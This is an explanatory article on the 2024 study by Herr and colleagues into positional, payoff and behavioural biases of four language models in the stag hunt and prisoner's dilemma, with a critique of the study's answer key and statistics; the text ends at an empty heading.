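# Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers? The 2024 study by Herr and co-authors of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

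## The two games and how the study tested the models

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), a study by Nathan Herr, Fernando Acero, Roberta Raileanu, María Pérez-Ortiz and Zhibin Li, tested how well four large language models choose in two classic two-player games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their choices changed with the order of the options, which letter was assigned to which payoffs, and the preferences given to the players. The models did markedly worse when one of these influences steered them away from the action the researchers count as correct.

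All five authors were at University College London, and Raileanu also belonged to FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 July 2024 and revised it on 16 July and 15 October. They presented a version under a different title, *Large Language Models Are Bad Game Theoretic Reasoners* (2024), at a workshop on language models and cognition at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). That version's abstract gives results for three models and leaves out GPT-4o, the newest of the four in the full paper. The October revision uses the template of the 2025 AAAI conference, a large general AI meeting, but the workshop version seems to be the last peer-reviewed one published.

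### The two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time without talking to each other, and each receives points that depend on both choices. Neither game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Herr and colleagues picked such games because they mix competition with cooperation, as most real-world interactions do.

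In the stag hunt, either of two hunters can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only by working together. In the tables below, the acting player is the model under test, and the fellow player is the imagined other player in its prompt. Each cell gives the acting player's points first.

| Stag hunt | Fellow player hunts stag | Fellow player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting player hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
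| **Acting player hunts hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. The stag hunt has two, one where both players hunt the stag and one where both hunt the hare. If both hunt the stag, a player who switched to the hare would get 4 instead of 5. If both hunt the hare, a player who switched to the stag would get 0 instead of 2. One player hunting the stag while the other hunts the hare is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter would get 2 instead of 0 by switching.

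Both hunters prefer the first equilibrium, but getting there takes some confidence in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the fellow player hunts the stag. The acting player then expects

- 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5*p* points from the stag, and
- 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* points from the hare.

The stag is the better choice when 5*p* is greater than 2 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. A self-interested hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets *p* at 1/2, expects 2.5 points from the stag and 3 from the hare, and should take the hare. When *p* is exactly 2/3, the two actions have the same expected score. This gives a third equilibrium, in which both hunters randomise and choose the stag with probability 2/3. Herr and colleagues list only the other two.

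In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects apart, and each must confess or stay silent. In the study's version, they serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Each player's points equal three minus the years in prison.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Fellow player stays silent | Fellow player confesses |
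|---|---|---|
| **Acting player stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Acting player confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player stays silent, confessing pays 3 points and silence pays 2. If the other player confesses, confessing pays 1 and silence pays 0. Confessing is worth one point more in either case, so a player who cares only about their own points does not need to estimate how likely the other is to confess, whereas in the stag hunt the best choice depends on the probability of the other player's choice. The only equilibrium is for both to confess. The dilemma is that they then get 1 point each, although both would have got 2 by staying silent.

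The cooperative action is to hunt the stag in the stag hunt and to stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. These actions are cooperative in different senses, because a self-interested player can have good reason to hunt the stag but never to stay silent in a game played once.

### What earlier studies had left open

By mid-2024 many researchers had tested language models on games like these. Some concluded that the models tended to cooperate. According to Herr and colleagues, both Xu and colleagues (2023) and Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that models chose the cooperative action more often than people do, even where it was mostly not the best choice. Other researchers changed the players' motives or the story around the game. Heydari and Lore (2024), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, summarised their 2023 work comparing the influence of a game's structure with that of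 its framing. Models in such experiments could usually follow a simple instruction, choosing the selfish action when told to be selfish.

Models did less well on harder tests. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides rational play into forming a desire, refining a belief about what is uncertain, and acting on both. Its three games included rock-paper-scissors and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum. Even GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, had trouble adopting unusual preferences, and models sometimes overlooked or altered a belief when choosing an action. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses board and card games to examine strategic reasoning in open competition.

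Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 tended to prefer an option labelled U to one labelled V, but they did not pursue it. Researchers working on multiple-choice tests had meanwhile found similar preferences on a larger scale and separated two sources. A model can favour an option because of its place in the list (positional bias) or because of its letter, wherever that letter appears (letter preference). This matters for the 2024 study because, if models have the same biases in games, a high rate of cooperation may come partly from how the prompt labels and orders the options. An experimenter who always labels the cooperative action A and names it first cannot tell whether the biases contributed.

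Herr and colleagues saw that researchers had studied models in games and had studied biases in question answering, but had paid less attention to how those biases affect play. Elif Akata and colleagues, in work on repeated games that began with a 2023 preprint, had already chosen pairs of letters such as J and F or Q and X that carry no hint of cooperation or defection, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a later study that reuses their prompts. Such letters keep one kind of bias out of the results but don't show how large it would have been, which Herr and colleagues wanted to know.

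### Sixteen prompts per game

Herr and co-authors kept the game fixed and changed the prompt one feature at a time. The prompt contains the rules, the points for each pair of choices and a line on what each player cares about. It never names the game or mentions stags, hares or prisoners, and the options are labelled A and B. They left the names out so that a model would have to work from the payoffs and could not rely on what it had read about two very famous games.

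Four features vary, each with two settings. The first is the order in which the prompt presents the options. Here, in paraphrase, is a stag hunt prompt in which A is the stag and comes first:

> You and another player choose between A and B at the same time. If you both choose A, you each gain 5 points. If you both choose B, you each gain 2. If one of you chooses A and the other chooses B, the one who chose A gains 0 and the one who chose B gains 4. You both put your own points first.

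And this is the same prompt with B first:

> You and another player choose between A and B at the same time. If you both choose A, you each gain 5 points. If you both choose B, you each gain 2. If you choose differently, the player who chose B gains 4 and the player who chose A gains 0. You each put your own points first.

A still means stag and the payoffs are the same in both versions, so a player who reasons from the points should give the same answer to both. But changing the order swaps whole sentences as well as the two letters, so the first number in the prompt is the 5 points for a shared stag in one version and the 2 points for a pair of hares in the other.

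The second feature is the payoff assignment, that is, whether A or B carries the payoffs of the cooperative action. Together with the order it gives four layouts, which are the same in both games:

| Option named first | Cooperative action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| A | B | A |
| B | B | A |
| B | A | B |

The remaining two features are the preferences of the acting player and the fellow player. The prompt gives each of them either a self-gain preference (put your own points first) or a common-gain preference (put both players' points first). With two orders, two payoff assignments and two possible preferences for each player, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts for each game.

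The fellow player exists only in the prompt, and no second model plays that role. The game lasts one round, and the model never learns the result. The prompt gives no probability that the fellow player will cooperate, so the stated preference is the only clue to what that player will do.

Each of the 16 prompts came in two forms. The answer-only form asked for just the letter. The chain-of-thought form asked the model to reason step by step in writing before giving the letter, which often helps models with arithmetic and logic. Herr and colleagues ran both forms on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, and on Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

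Herr and co-authors ran every set-up 100 times because a language model normally picks each token, or piece of text, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The answer-only runs used a temperature of 1.0, a common default. The chain-of-thought runs used 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the results were averaged, because a random difference early in the reasoning can change the letter chosen at the end. To identify the model's underlying leaning, they looked at the token it gave the highest probability when making its choice. If the 100 runs apply at each temperature separately, which the paper leaves unclear, every model gave 1,600 answer-only and 4,800 chain-of-thought responses per game.

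An appendix adds smaller experiments with 20 runs per set-up. In some, the prompt named the game or gave GPT-4o the rules as a bulleted list or Python code. Another compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Three biases and an answer key

The authors used the 16 prompts to measure three tendencies, which they call systematic biases. Positional bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. To detect it, they compared how often a model answered A and B in the eight prompts that present A first and in the eight that present B first. Each order occurs equally often with every payoff assignment and every pair of preferences, so those differences cancel out.

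Herr and co-authors use "payoff bias" for a tendency towards the action that could bring the largest possible gain, either for the player alone or for both players together. They contrast this with choosing the action with the highest expected gain, which takes into account everything the other player might do. In the stag hunt, choosing the stag could bring both the largest individual payoff (5) and the largest joint payoff (10). In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets the largest individual payoff (3) by confessing alone, but the largest joint payoff (4) requires both players to stay silent. To test for payoff bias, the study compares the eight prompts in which A is the cooperative action with the eight in which B is.

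A model shows behavioural bias when it links the letter of an action to the preference stated in the prompt. Herr and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to answer A when told to prioritise the common gain and B when told to prioritise its own, regardless of the other player's preference. A is the cooperative action in only half of the prompts, so the payoffs cannot explain this link. The study does not separately test whether a model simply prefers one letter.

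To speak of performance they also needed a rule for which action is right. Their answer key depends on the preferences of both players:

| Acting player's preference | Fellow player's preference | Correct in the stag hunt | Correct in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-gain | Common-gain | Stag | Stay silent |
| Common-gain | Self-gain | Hare | Confess |
| Self-gain | Common-gain | Stag | Confess |
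| Self-gain | Self-gain | Hare | Confess |

In the appendix, Herr and co-authors use "Common-Gain" and "Self-Gain" as names for the actions themselves. In the stag hunt these must mean the stag and the hare, because they also say that each is correct in half of the set-ups. The correct action there matches the fellow player's preference, regardless of the acting player's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is correct only when both players have the common-gain preference, so confessing is correct in 12 of the 16 prompts. A figure caption in one version of the paper instead describes performance as choosing the Nash equilibrium. That would not give a single correct answer in the stag hunt, where each action is part of a Nash equilibrium.

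Using the answer key, Herr and co-authors sorted the prompts for each model and each bias. They call a prompt aligned when the action the model leans towards is correct, and misaligned when it is wrong. These terms don't refer to aligning AI with human values. The drop in performance they report is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

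## What the four models chose

All four models changed their answers when the order of the options changed. In the answer-only stag hunt, GPT-4o answered A in 25.0% of runs when A came first and in 73.9% when B came first. GPT-4-Turbo's share of A answers also rose, from 25.5% to 45.6%. GPT-3.5's fell from 67.1% to 0%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 99.9% to 50.0%. A player who considered only the points would have answered A equally often in both orders.

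Because Herr and colleagues counted each model's most probable letter, the answer-only results should hardly vary between runs of the same prompt. Many of these results are close to a multiple of 12.5%, the weight of one prompt among eight. GPT-4o's 25.0% probably means it always answered A to two of the eight prompts and never to the other six.

### Separating position from letter

Swapping the order of the options can show whether a model prefers a position, a letter, or both. Suppose a model responds only to position and picks the first option 80% of the time. It will answer A in 80% of runs when A comes first and in 20% when B does, an average of 50%. A model that responds only to the letter will answer A equally often in both orders, so it will pick the first option half the time on average. Averaged over both orders, the share of first-option answers therefore measures the preference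 for a position, and the share of B answers measures the preference for a letter.

For GPT-3.5 in the answer-only stag hunt, the averages are

- first option: (67.1 + 100.0) / 2 ≈ 84%, and
- letter B: (32.9 + 100.0) / 2 ≈ 66%.

For GPT-4o they are

- first option: (25.0 + 26.1) / 2 ≈ 26%, and
- letter B: (75.0 + 26.1) / 2 ≈ 51%.

GPT-4o thus chose the second option about 74% of the time and had no preference for either letter. The next table shows the same calculation for every answer-only result.

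| Game and model | Chose A when A came first | Chose A when B came first | Chose the first option (average) | Chose B (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.5% | 45.6% | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 73.9% | 26% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 50.0% | 75% | 25% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 0.0% | 83% | 67% |
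| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.0% | 15.3% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 30.6% | 75.0% | 28% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75% | 25% |

In the answer-only prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the option labelled B, whether it came first or second. It chose B in 75.0% of runs when B came second and in 84.8% when B came first. Overall, it chose the first option slightly more often than the second, although Herr and colleagues write that it tends to select the second.

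Step-by-step reasoning changed these patterns but did not remove them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order had little effect on GPT-3.5, which answered A in 56.8% of runs when A came first and 50.6% when B did. GPT-4-Turbo's preference for B in that game almost vanished, but it now chose the second option 61% of the time. GPT-4o still answered A far less often when A came first (25.3%) than when B did (67.9%). In the stag hunt, Llama-3-8B switched to favoring the second option, which it chose about 60% of the time.

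### Letters and stated preferences

The letter a model chose also depended on the preference in its prompt. With chain-of-thought prompts in the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 answered A in 72.5% of runs when told to put the common gain first and in 17.0% when told to put its own gain first. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite pattern, answering A in 39.9% of common-gain runs and 64.8% of self-gain runs. Both models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. The study calls these gaps behavioural bias. They were much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, the widest being 13 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo in the prisoner's dilemma with answer-only prompts.

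The answer-only results for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B show a simpler pattern when compared with the results for order, although they look like the same tendency. Llama-3-8B answered A in every self-gain prompt and half of the common-gain prompts. It also answered A in nearly every prompt that named A first and half of those that named B first. The only pattern that fits all four figures is that Llama-3-8B answered A unless the prompt combined a common-gain preference with B in first place, in which case it answered B. Neither the payoffs nor the fellow player's preference made any difference.

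The same reasoning applies to GPT-3.5. When B came first in the prompt, it always answered B. When A came first, it always answered A if told to prioritize the common gain, and about a third of the time if told to prioritize its own. So when told to prioritize the common gain and asked for only a letter, both models gave whichever letter came first.

### How often the models cooperated

Herr and co-authors also report how often each model chose the cooperative action, averaged over all 16 prompts.

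| Model | Stag, answer-only | Stag, chain-of-thought | Silence, answer-only | Silence, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.8% | 57.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 72.7% | 79.8% | 43.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 79.9% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.1% | 60.7% | 50.0% | 43.2% |

A separate breakdown by payoff assignment implies lower answer-only stag rates of 69% for GPT-4-Turbo and 68% for GPT-4o. That breakdown also conflicts with the study's other figures on how often the two models answered A, so the higher rates are probably right.

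A model can cooperate about half the time even if its choices don't depend on the game. Llama-3-8B hunted the stag in half of the answer-only runs because the design gave the stag each letter and each position equally often. If A had always been named first, Llama-3-8B would have cooperated every time when A meant stag and never when A meant hare. GPT-4-Turbo's 43.3% rate of silence in the answer-only prisoner's dilemma is just as misleading, because the model stayed silent in 13.4% of runs when silence was labelled A and 73.1% when it was labelled B.

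GPT-4o favoured the cooperative action under both labels, as did GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning. Herr and colleagues attribute these choices to payoff bias, a "skewed attention" to the largest possible gain. They disagree with earlier researchers, who had taken such results as a sign that language models are inclined to cooperate.

Part of this argument holds up well, because GPT-4o was not simply doing what the prompt asked in the prisoner's dilemma. It stayed silent in 72.2% of all answer-only runs, but only half of those runs gave it a common-gain preference. Even if it stayed silent in all of that half, it must also have stayed silent in at least 44% of the runs that told it to put its own points first, where it should always have confessed.

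It is harder to say whether the models were drawn to a large number. The stag hunt results can't settle this, because hunting the stag offers both the largest individual payoff and the largest joint payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model drawn to the largest individual payoff would have confessed. A model that stayed silent could have been drawn to the largest joint payoff, but a general inclination to cooperate would lead to the same choice. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would have needed games in which cooperating doesn't lead to the largest joint payoff, but they used only one set of payoffs per game.

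### Contradictory reasoning

Herr and co-authors reprint typical chain-of-thought answers from GPT-4-Turbo to prompts in which both players prioritized their own points. When A was the stag and was listed first, the answer was that A risked 0 points while B, the hare, guaranteed at least 2, so "the safer and potentially more rewarding choice is B".

With the payoffs swapped, so that A was the hare and B the stag, GPT-4-Turbo again called B "the safer and potentially more rewarding option". It gave B's worst case as 0 points in the same sentence, but never mentioned that A now guaranteed 2.

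The model made a similar mistake in the prisoner's dilemma. When confession was labelled A and named first, it chose silence, and its stated reason was that B "guarantees at least 2 points if both choose B". B doesn't guarantee 2 points, because it gives 0 if the other player confesses. In the other three layouts of each game, the model compared the worst cases correctly and chose the hare in the stag hunt and confession in the prisoner's dilemma.

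Herr and colleagues interpret this as the model leaning towards an answer and then producing reasons that fit it. The excerpts are consistent with that interpretation, and the same layout led to errors in both games, which makes a random slip less likely. But a model that misreads the payoffs in that layout would produce the same text, and a few selected answers cannot rule that out.

### Other prompts and an untuned model

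Herr and co-authors used their smaller experiments with GPT-4o to check whether the wording of the original prompt had caused the biases. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of A answers when A came first, and the second is the share when B came first.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Stag hunt, answer-only | Stag hunt, chain-of-thought | Prisoner's dilemma, answer-only | Prisoner's dilemma, chain-of-thought |
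|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25%, 76% | 30%, 54% | 36%, 75% | 31%, 69% |
| Game named | 43%, 68% | 26%, 56% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 49% |
| Bulleted list | 26%, 53% | 36%, 59% | 25%, 63% | 20%, 58% |
| Python code | 21%, 77% | 26%, 73% | 66%, 58% | 30%, 62% |

Most of the order effect remained in the list and code versions, except in the answer-only prisoner's dilemma in code, where the gap shrank and changed direction. Naming the game removed the order effect from the prisoner's dilemma but left it unchanged in the stag hunt when the model reasoned first.

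Naming the game also changed what GPT-4o chose. With chain-of-thought prompts, its rate of silence fell from about 63% to 30% when the prompt mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, and its rate of stag hunting fell from 78% to 57% when the prompt mentioned the stag hunt. Both rates moved closer to the answer key's 25% and 50%. GPT-4o had probably learned how these games work from its training text and could use that knowledge once it had the name. Herr and colleagues conclude that the biases are inherent in the model, because some bias remained under every prompt. But the results for the named prisoner's dilemma suggest that the order effect, at least, depends on how well the model recognises the problem.

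The remaining extra experiment compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, only the order of the options clearly affected its answers. After tuning, the order and the stated preferences mattered about equally, and the biases were weaker overall. Tuning also seems to have introduced the link between letters and preferences.

### Comparison with people

Herr and co-authors took their human benchmark from a laboratory experiment reported in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2019). In the experiment, 185 students in Rome each played four stag hunts for real money, with a new partner every time. Of these students, 88 had ten seconds per choice and the other 97 had no time limit. The hare was option A and the stag was option B in every game. Herr and co-authors calculated that people chose the stag 62% of the time under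 time pressure and 52.5% without it, close to the published 62.85% and 52.32%.

The students also responded to the payoffs. *A Social Heuristics Hypothesis for the Stag Hunt*, an earlier working paper by Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2017) on the same experiment, breaks the choices down by game. In the game most favourable to the stag, a player had reason to hunt it only if they thought the partner was at least 5/8 likely to do the same, and 68% of choices were for the stag. In the least favourable game, the threshold was 7/8 and 42% of choices were for the stag.

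Herr and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar instructions. They ran 400 games with answer-only prompts, to match the time pressure, and 400 with reasoning. They then repeated the test with the labels swapped, which nobody had done with the students.

| Player | Stag is B: chose stag | Stag is A: chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| People, ten-second limit | 62% | not tested |
| People, no limit | 52.5% | not tested |
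| GPT-4o, answer-only | 100% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 95% | 0% |

GPT-4o chose the option labelled B in an average of 97.5% of games when B was the stag and 87.65% when B was the hare. A always came first in these prompts, so B was always the second option. In the main experiment, GPT-4o favoured the second position but showed no preference for a letter, so position is more likely than the label to explain its choices here.

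The swap is the most informative part of this comparison. The difference between a model's rate of 100% and the human rate of 62% means little by itself, because the human figure averages over many people with different attitudes to risk, while the model's figure comes from one model answering the same questions repeatedly. The first version of the study assumed that people would not change their choices if the labels changed. The revised version suggests that people have a weak bias towards B. The data support neither claim, because a student who chose B may have wanted the stag.

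Other experiments show that labels also affect people's choices. Wolff (2021), in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, studied games whose options carried labels such as A, B, A and A. People chose in much the same way across quite different games and when betting on one of the options in a lottery.

Words with a social meaning can also affect choices. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Language models can react far more strongly to such framing. From the charts in Lorè and Heydari's 2023 work, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 never cooperated when a prisoner's dilemma was presented as a business meeting, but cooperated 99% of the time when the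 story was about friends.

Labels affect people less uniformly. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) replaced the labels A and B with "I cooperate" and "I cheat". Cooperation rose only in the experiment where partners punished cheating. Mieth and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In one, people cooperated less when the options were called cooperation and competition than when they had letters, perhaps because the words made the payoffs easier to understand. In the other, by Zhong and colleagues, calling the game a "trust game" or a "cutthroat game" raised cooperation, although most participants said they ignored the name.

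Order also affects people's choices, at least from one game to the next. Vlaev and Chater (2007), in *Context effects in games*, found that people's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether they had just played a version that encouraged cooperation or one that discouraged it. None of these experiments swapped a plain A and B in a two-option stag hunt, so it is unknown how far people would have behaved like GPT-4o in that test.

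## What the accuracy and significance figures can show

Herr and colleagues calculated how far each model's accuracy dropped on misaligned prompts, where its bias favored the wrong answer, and averaged the drops over the three biases. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

| Model | Stag hunt, answer-only | Stag hunt, chain-of-thought | Stag hunt, average | Prisoner's dilemma, answer-only | Prisoner's dilemma, chain-of-thought | Prisoner's dilemma, average |
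|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 32 | 36.9 | 19.4 | 28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 23.3 | 26.9 | 25 | 4.8 | 27.8 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 33.6 | 34 | 36.2 | 31.3 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 22.4 | 28 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 24 |

In the workshop version, Llama-3-8B's average stag hunt drop is 29 points instead of 28. Herr and colleagues conclude from these figures that biases badly damage the models' play, that GPT-4o suffers most even though it was the newest model, and that step-by-step reasoning helps most models but does not eliminate the problem. The calculations below use the study's published numbers but are not in the study itself.

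### Why the stag hunt drops repeat the choice frequencies

Take a model that leans towards the second option. In the stag hunt, the correct action comes second in exactly half of the prompts. Let *q*₁ be how often the model picks the second option in that half, and *q*₂ how often it does so in the other half, where the second option is wrong. Its accuracy is *q*₁ in the aligned half and 1 − *q*₂ in the misaligned half, so the drop is

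*q*₁ − (1 − *q*₂) = *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1 = 2*q* − 1,

where *q* is the average of the two. The drop therefore depends only on how often the model takes its favoured option overall. The same holds for the other two biases, because the answer key also makes the stag correct half the time and each letter correct half the time under either preference.

For GPT-4o with answer-only prompts, the drops are

- position: it chose the second option 74.45% of the time, which gives 48.9 points,
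- payoff: it chose the stag 75.6% of the time, which gives 51.2 points, and
- behaviour: it matched A to common-gain and B to self-gain 50.55% of the time, which gives 1.1 points.

These values average 33.7, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation works for the other models. In a few chain-of-thought runs, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B gave neither letter, so the table shows the share of the favoured choice minus the share of the less favoured one.

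| Model and prompt | Position | Payoff | Behaviour | Average | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer-only | 67.1 | 3.6 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, answer-only | 20.1 | 45.4 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o, answer-only | 48.9 | 51.2 | 1.1 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, answer-only | 49.9 | 0.2 | 50.1 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 16.9 | 15.6 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
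| GPT-4-Turbo, chain-of-thought | 17.2 | 59.5 | 4.0 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 29.8 | 59.8 | 11.3 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought | 20.8 | 21.8 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 22.4 |

So the stag hunt drops restate the choice frequencies and are not separate evidence that the biases do harm. They are also very weak evidence about accuracy. A player who always followed the answer key would have no drop, because they would pick each position half the time and the stag half the time, but a player who flipped a coin or was wrong every time would have no drop either.

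A model that always hunted the stag would have a payoff drop of 100 points and no drop for the other biases, for an average of 33.3. A model that always picked the first option would get the same average. The highest possible average is 50, because a model can't always pick the first option and also always hunt the stag.

Herr and colleagues also found that models with stronger biases, as measured by statistical significance, had larger drops. The correlation was 0.85 in the stag hunt and 0.70 in the prisoner's dilemma, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For positional bias, the significance test compares the share of A answers in the two orders. For GPT-4o with answer-only prompts, these shares differ by 48.9 points, which is also the size of the drop, so a high correlation in the stag hunt was close to inevitable.

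Each correlation also uses only eight data points, one for each combination of model and prompt form. With that few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.707 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The prisoner's dilemma correlation of 0.70 is just below that threshold, although the study describes it as significant.

### Disputable answers in the key

The answer key tells a common-gain player to confess when the fellow player has a self-gain preference. If common-gain means getting the most points for both players together, this is wrong. The joint totals are:

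| Game and fellow player's choice | Joint total if the acting player cooperates | Joint total if not |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, fellow player hunts stag | 10 | 4 |
| Stag hunt, fellow player hunts hare | 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fellow player stays silent | 4 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fellow player confesses | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, silence adds a point to the joint total whatever the other player does. A player who wanted the highest total would stay silent in all eight common-gain prompts, but the key marks silence as correct in only four.

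In the stag hunt, choosing the stag never lowers the joint total, so a common-gain player can choose it in all eight of their prompts, although the two actions tie against a hare hunter. A self-gain player facing a common-gain partner should also expect that partner to hunt the stag, and gets 5 points instead of 4 by doing the same. The stag is therefore a right answer in 12 of the 16 prompts, or 75%. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o chose it 73% to 80% of the time. What Herr and colleagues describe as attention to the largest gain could be partly a sensible response to the instructions. The overall rates are not enough to tell, because the study does not report how often each model chose the stag under each pair of preferences.

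The key is reasonable if "common-gain" describes a conditional cooperator, someone who wants the best joint result but won't be exploited by a selfish partner. Such a player would confess against a self-gain player and copy the partner's action in the stag hunt, which matches the key. Which reading fits better depends on the exact words the models saw, but the paper prints its prompt with a blank where the preference goes.

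In the remaining stag hunt case, with two self-gain players, the best choice depends on what each player expects the other to do. The answer key counts the hare as correct, although the prompt gives no probability to compare with the two-thirds threshold. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave out individual preferences. They built a benchmark of 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as these, and they report how often models choose the socially beneficial action. A model that always cooperated would score much higher on this measure than under the 2024 key.

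The key also conflicts with the study's own test for payoff bias. A perfect player in the prisoner's dilemma would stay silent in 25% of the prompts and confess in 75%. This player would answer A in 25% of the prompts where A means silence and in 75% of those where A means confessing. The test compares these two shares, so it would show a strong payoff bias in a player who made no mistakes.

### One hundred runs of the same prompt

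Herr and colleagues tested each bias with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a two-by-two table at least as uneven as the observed one would be if its rows and columns were unrelated. Suppose a model answers A to two of the eight prompts that name A first and to six of the eight that name B first. If order made no difference, there would be 12,870 equally likely ways to distribute the eight A answers among the 16 prompts. In 849 of these, two or fewer fall in the A-first group, and in another 849, six or more do. The chance of a split at least this uneven is 1,698 / 12,870, or about 0.13.

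The p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The paper's appendix contains a common mistake, which is to interpret a p-value below 0.05 as meaning that the no-effect hypothesis has less than a 5% chance of being true.

The example is close to what GPT-4o did in the answer-only stag hunt. But the study's p-values are far smaller than 0.13 because it counted runs instead of prompts. In the answer-only prisoner's dilemma, for example, Llama-3-8B answered A in all 800 runs with A first and in 400 of the 800 with B first, which gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The two preferences produced the same split, and the payoff assignment made no difference. The study reports the negative logarithm of p, and on that scale the three results average 99.7, which matches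 the published figure. With prompts as the units, the same split is 8 of 8 against 4 of 8, and p is about 0.08.

Fisher's test assumes that the cases are independent, but 100 answers to one prompt are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the problem by dividing the variation in a model's scores into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers to each question. Repeating a question reduces only the second part. In the study by Herr and co-authors, that part was already close to zero with answer-only prompts, so the 99 repeat runs of a prompt added almost no information.

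The survey statistician Kish defined the "design effect" as 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per group and *ρ* is how strongly answers in a group resemble each other, according to *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). When all 100 answers to a prompt are the same, *ρ* is 1 and the design effect is 100. Dividing 1,600 runs by 100 leaves 16 independent cases, one for each prompt. *GYROval* also describes an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

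Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists it as a common failure in research on language models, along with significance inflated by answers that hardly vary. Lin recommends deciding on the unit of analysis before the experiment. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and then calculating the uncertainty across questions. Another method is to resample whole groups of answers, as *evalci* (2026), a programming library for comparing models, does. With 16 prompts, though, the standard corrections are unreliable. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points.

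A paired test would suit this experiment better than Fisher's, because every prompt has a counterpart with the options in the other order. The test would count only the pairs in which the model changed its answer and check whether the changes mostly went one way. GPT-4o's shares of roughly two in eight and six in eight require at least four changes. If there were exactly four, all from B to A, p would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If all eight pairs changed in the same direction, p would be about 0.008. A test could detect smaller changes by using the probability the model gives each letter, which Miller recommends for prompts that ask for an immediate answer.

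The repeated runs leave almost no doubt that GPT-4o's biases on these 16 prompts were real. The tiny p-values mislead only when readers take them as evidence about other payoffs, wordings or games. The smaller experiments with lists and code are more useful for testing whether the biases extend beyond the original prompts than another thousand runs of those prompts would be, although they tested only GPT-4o and kept the same payoffs.

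### Reasoning, and whether GPT-4o did worst

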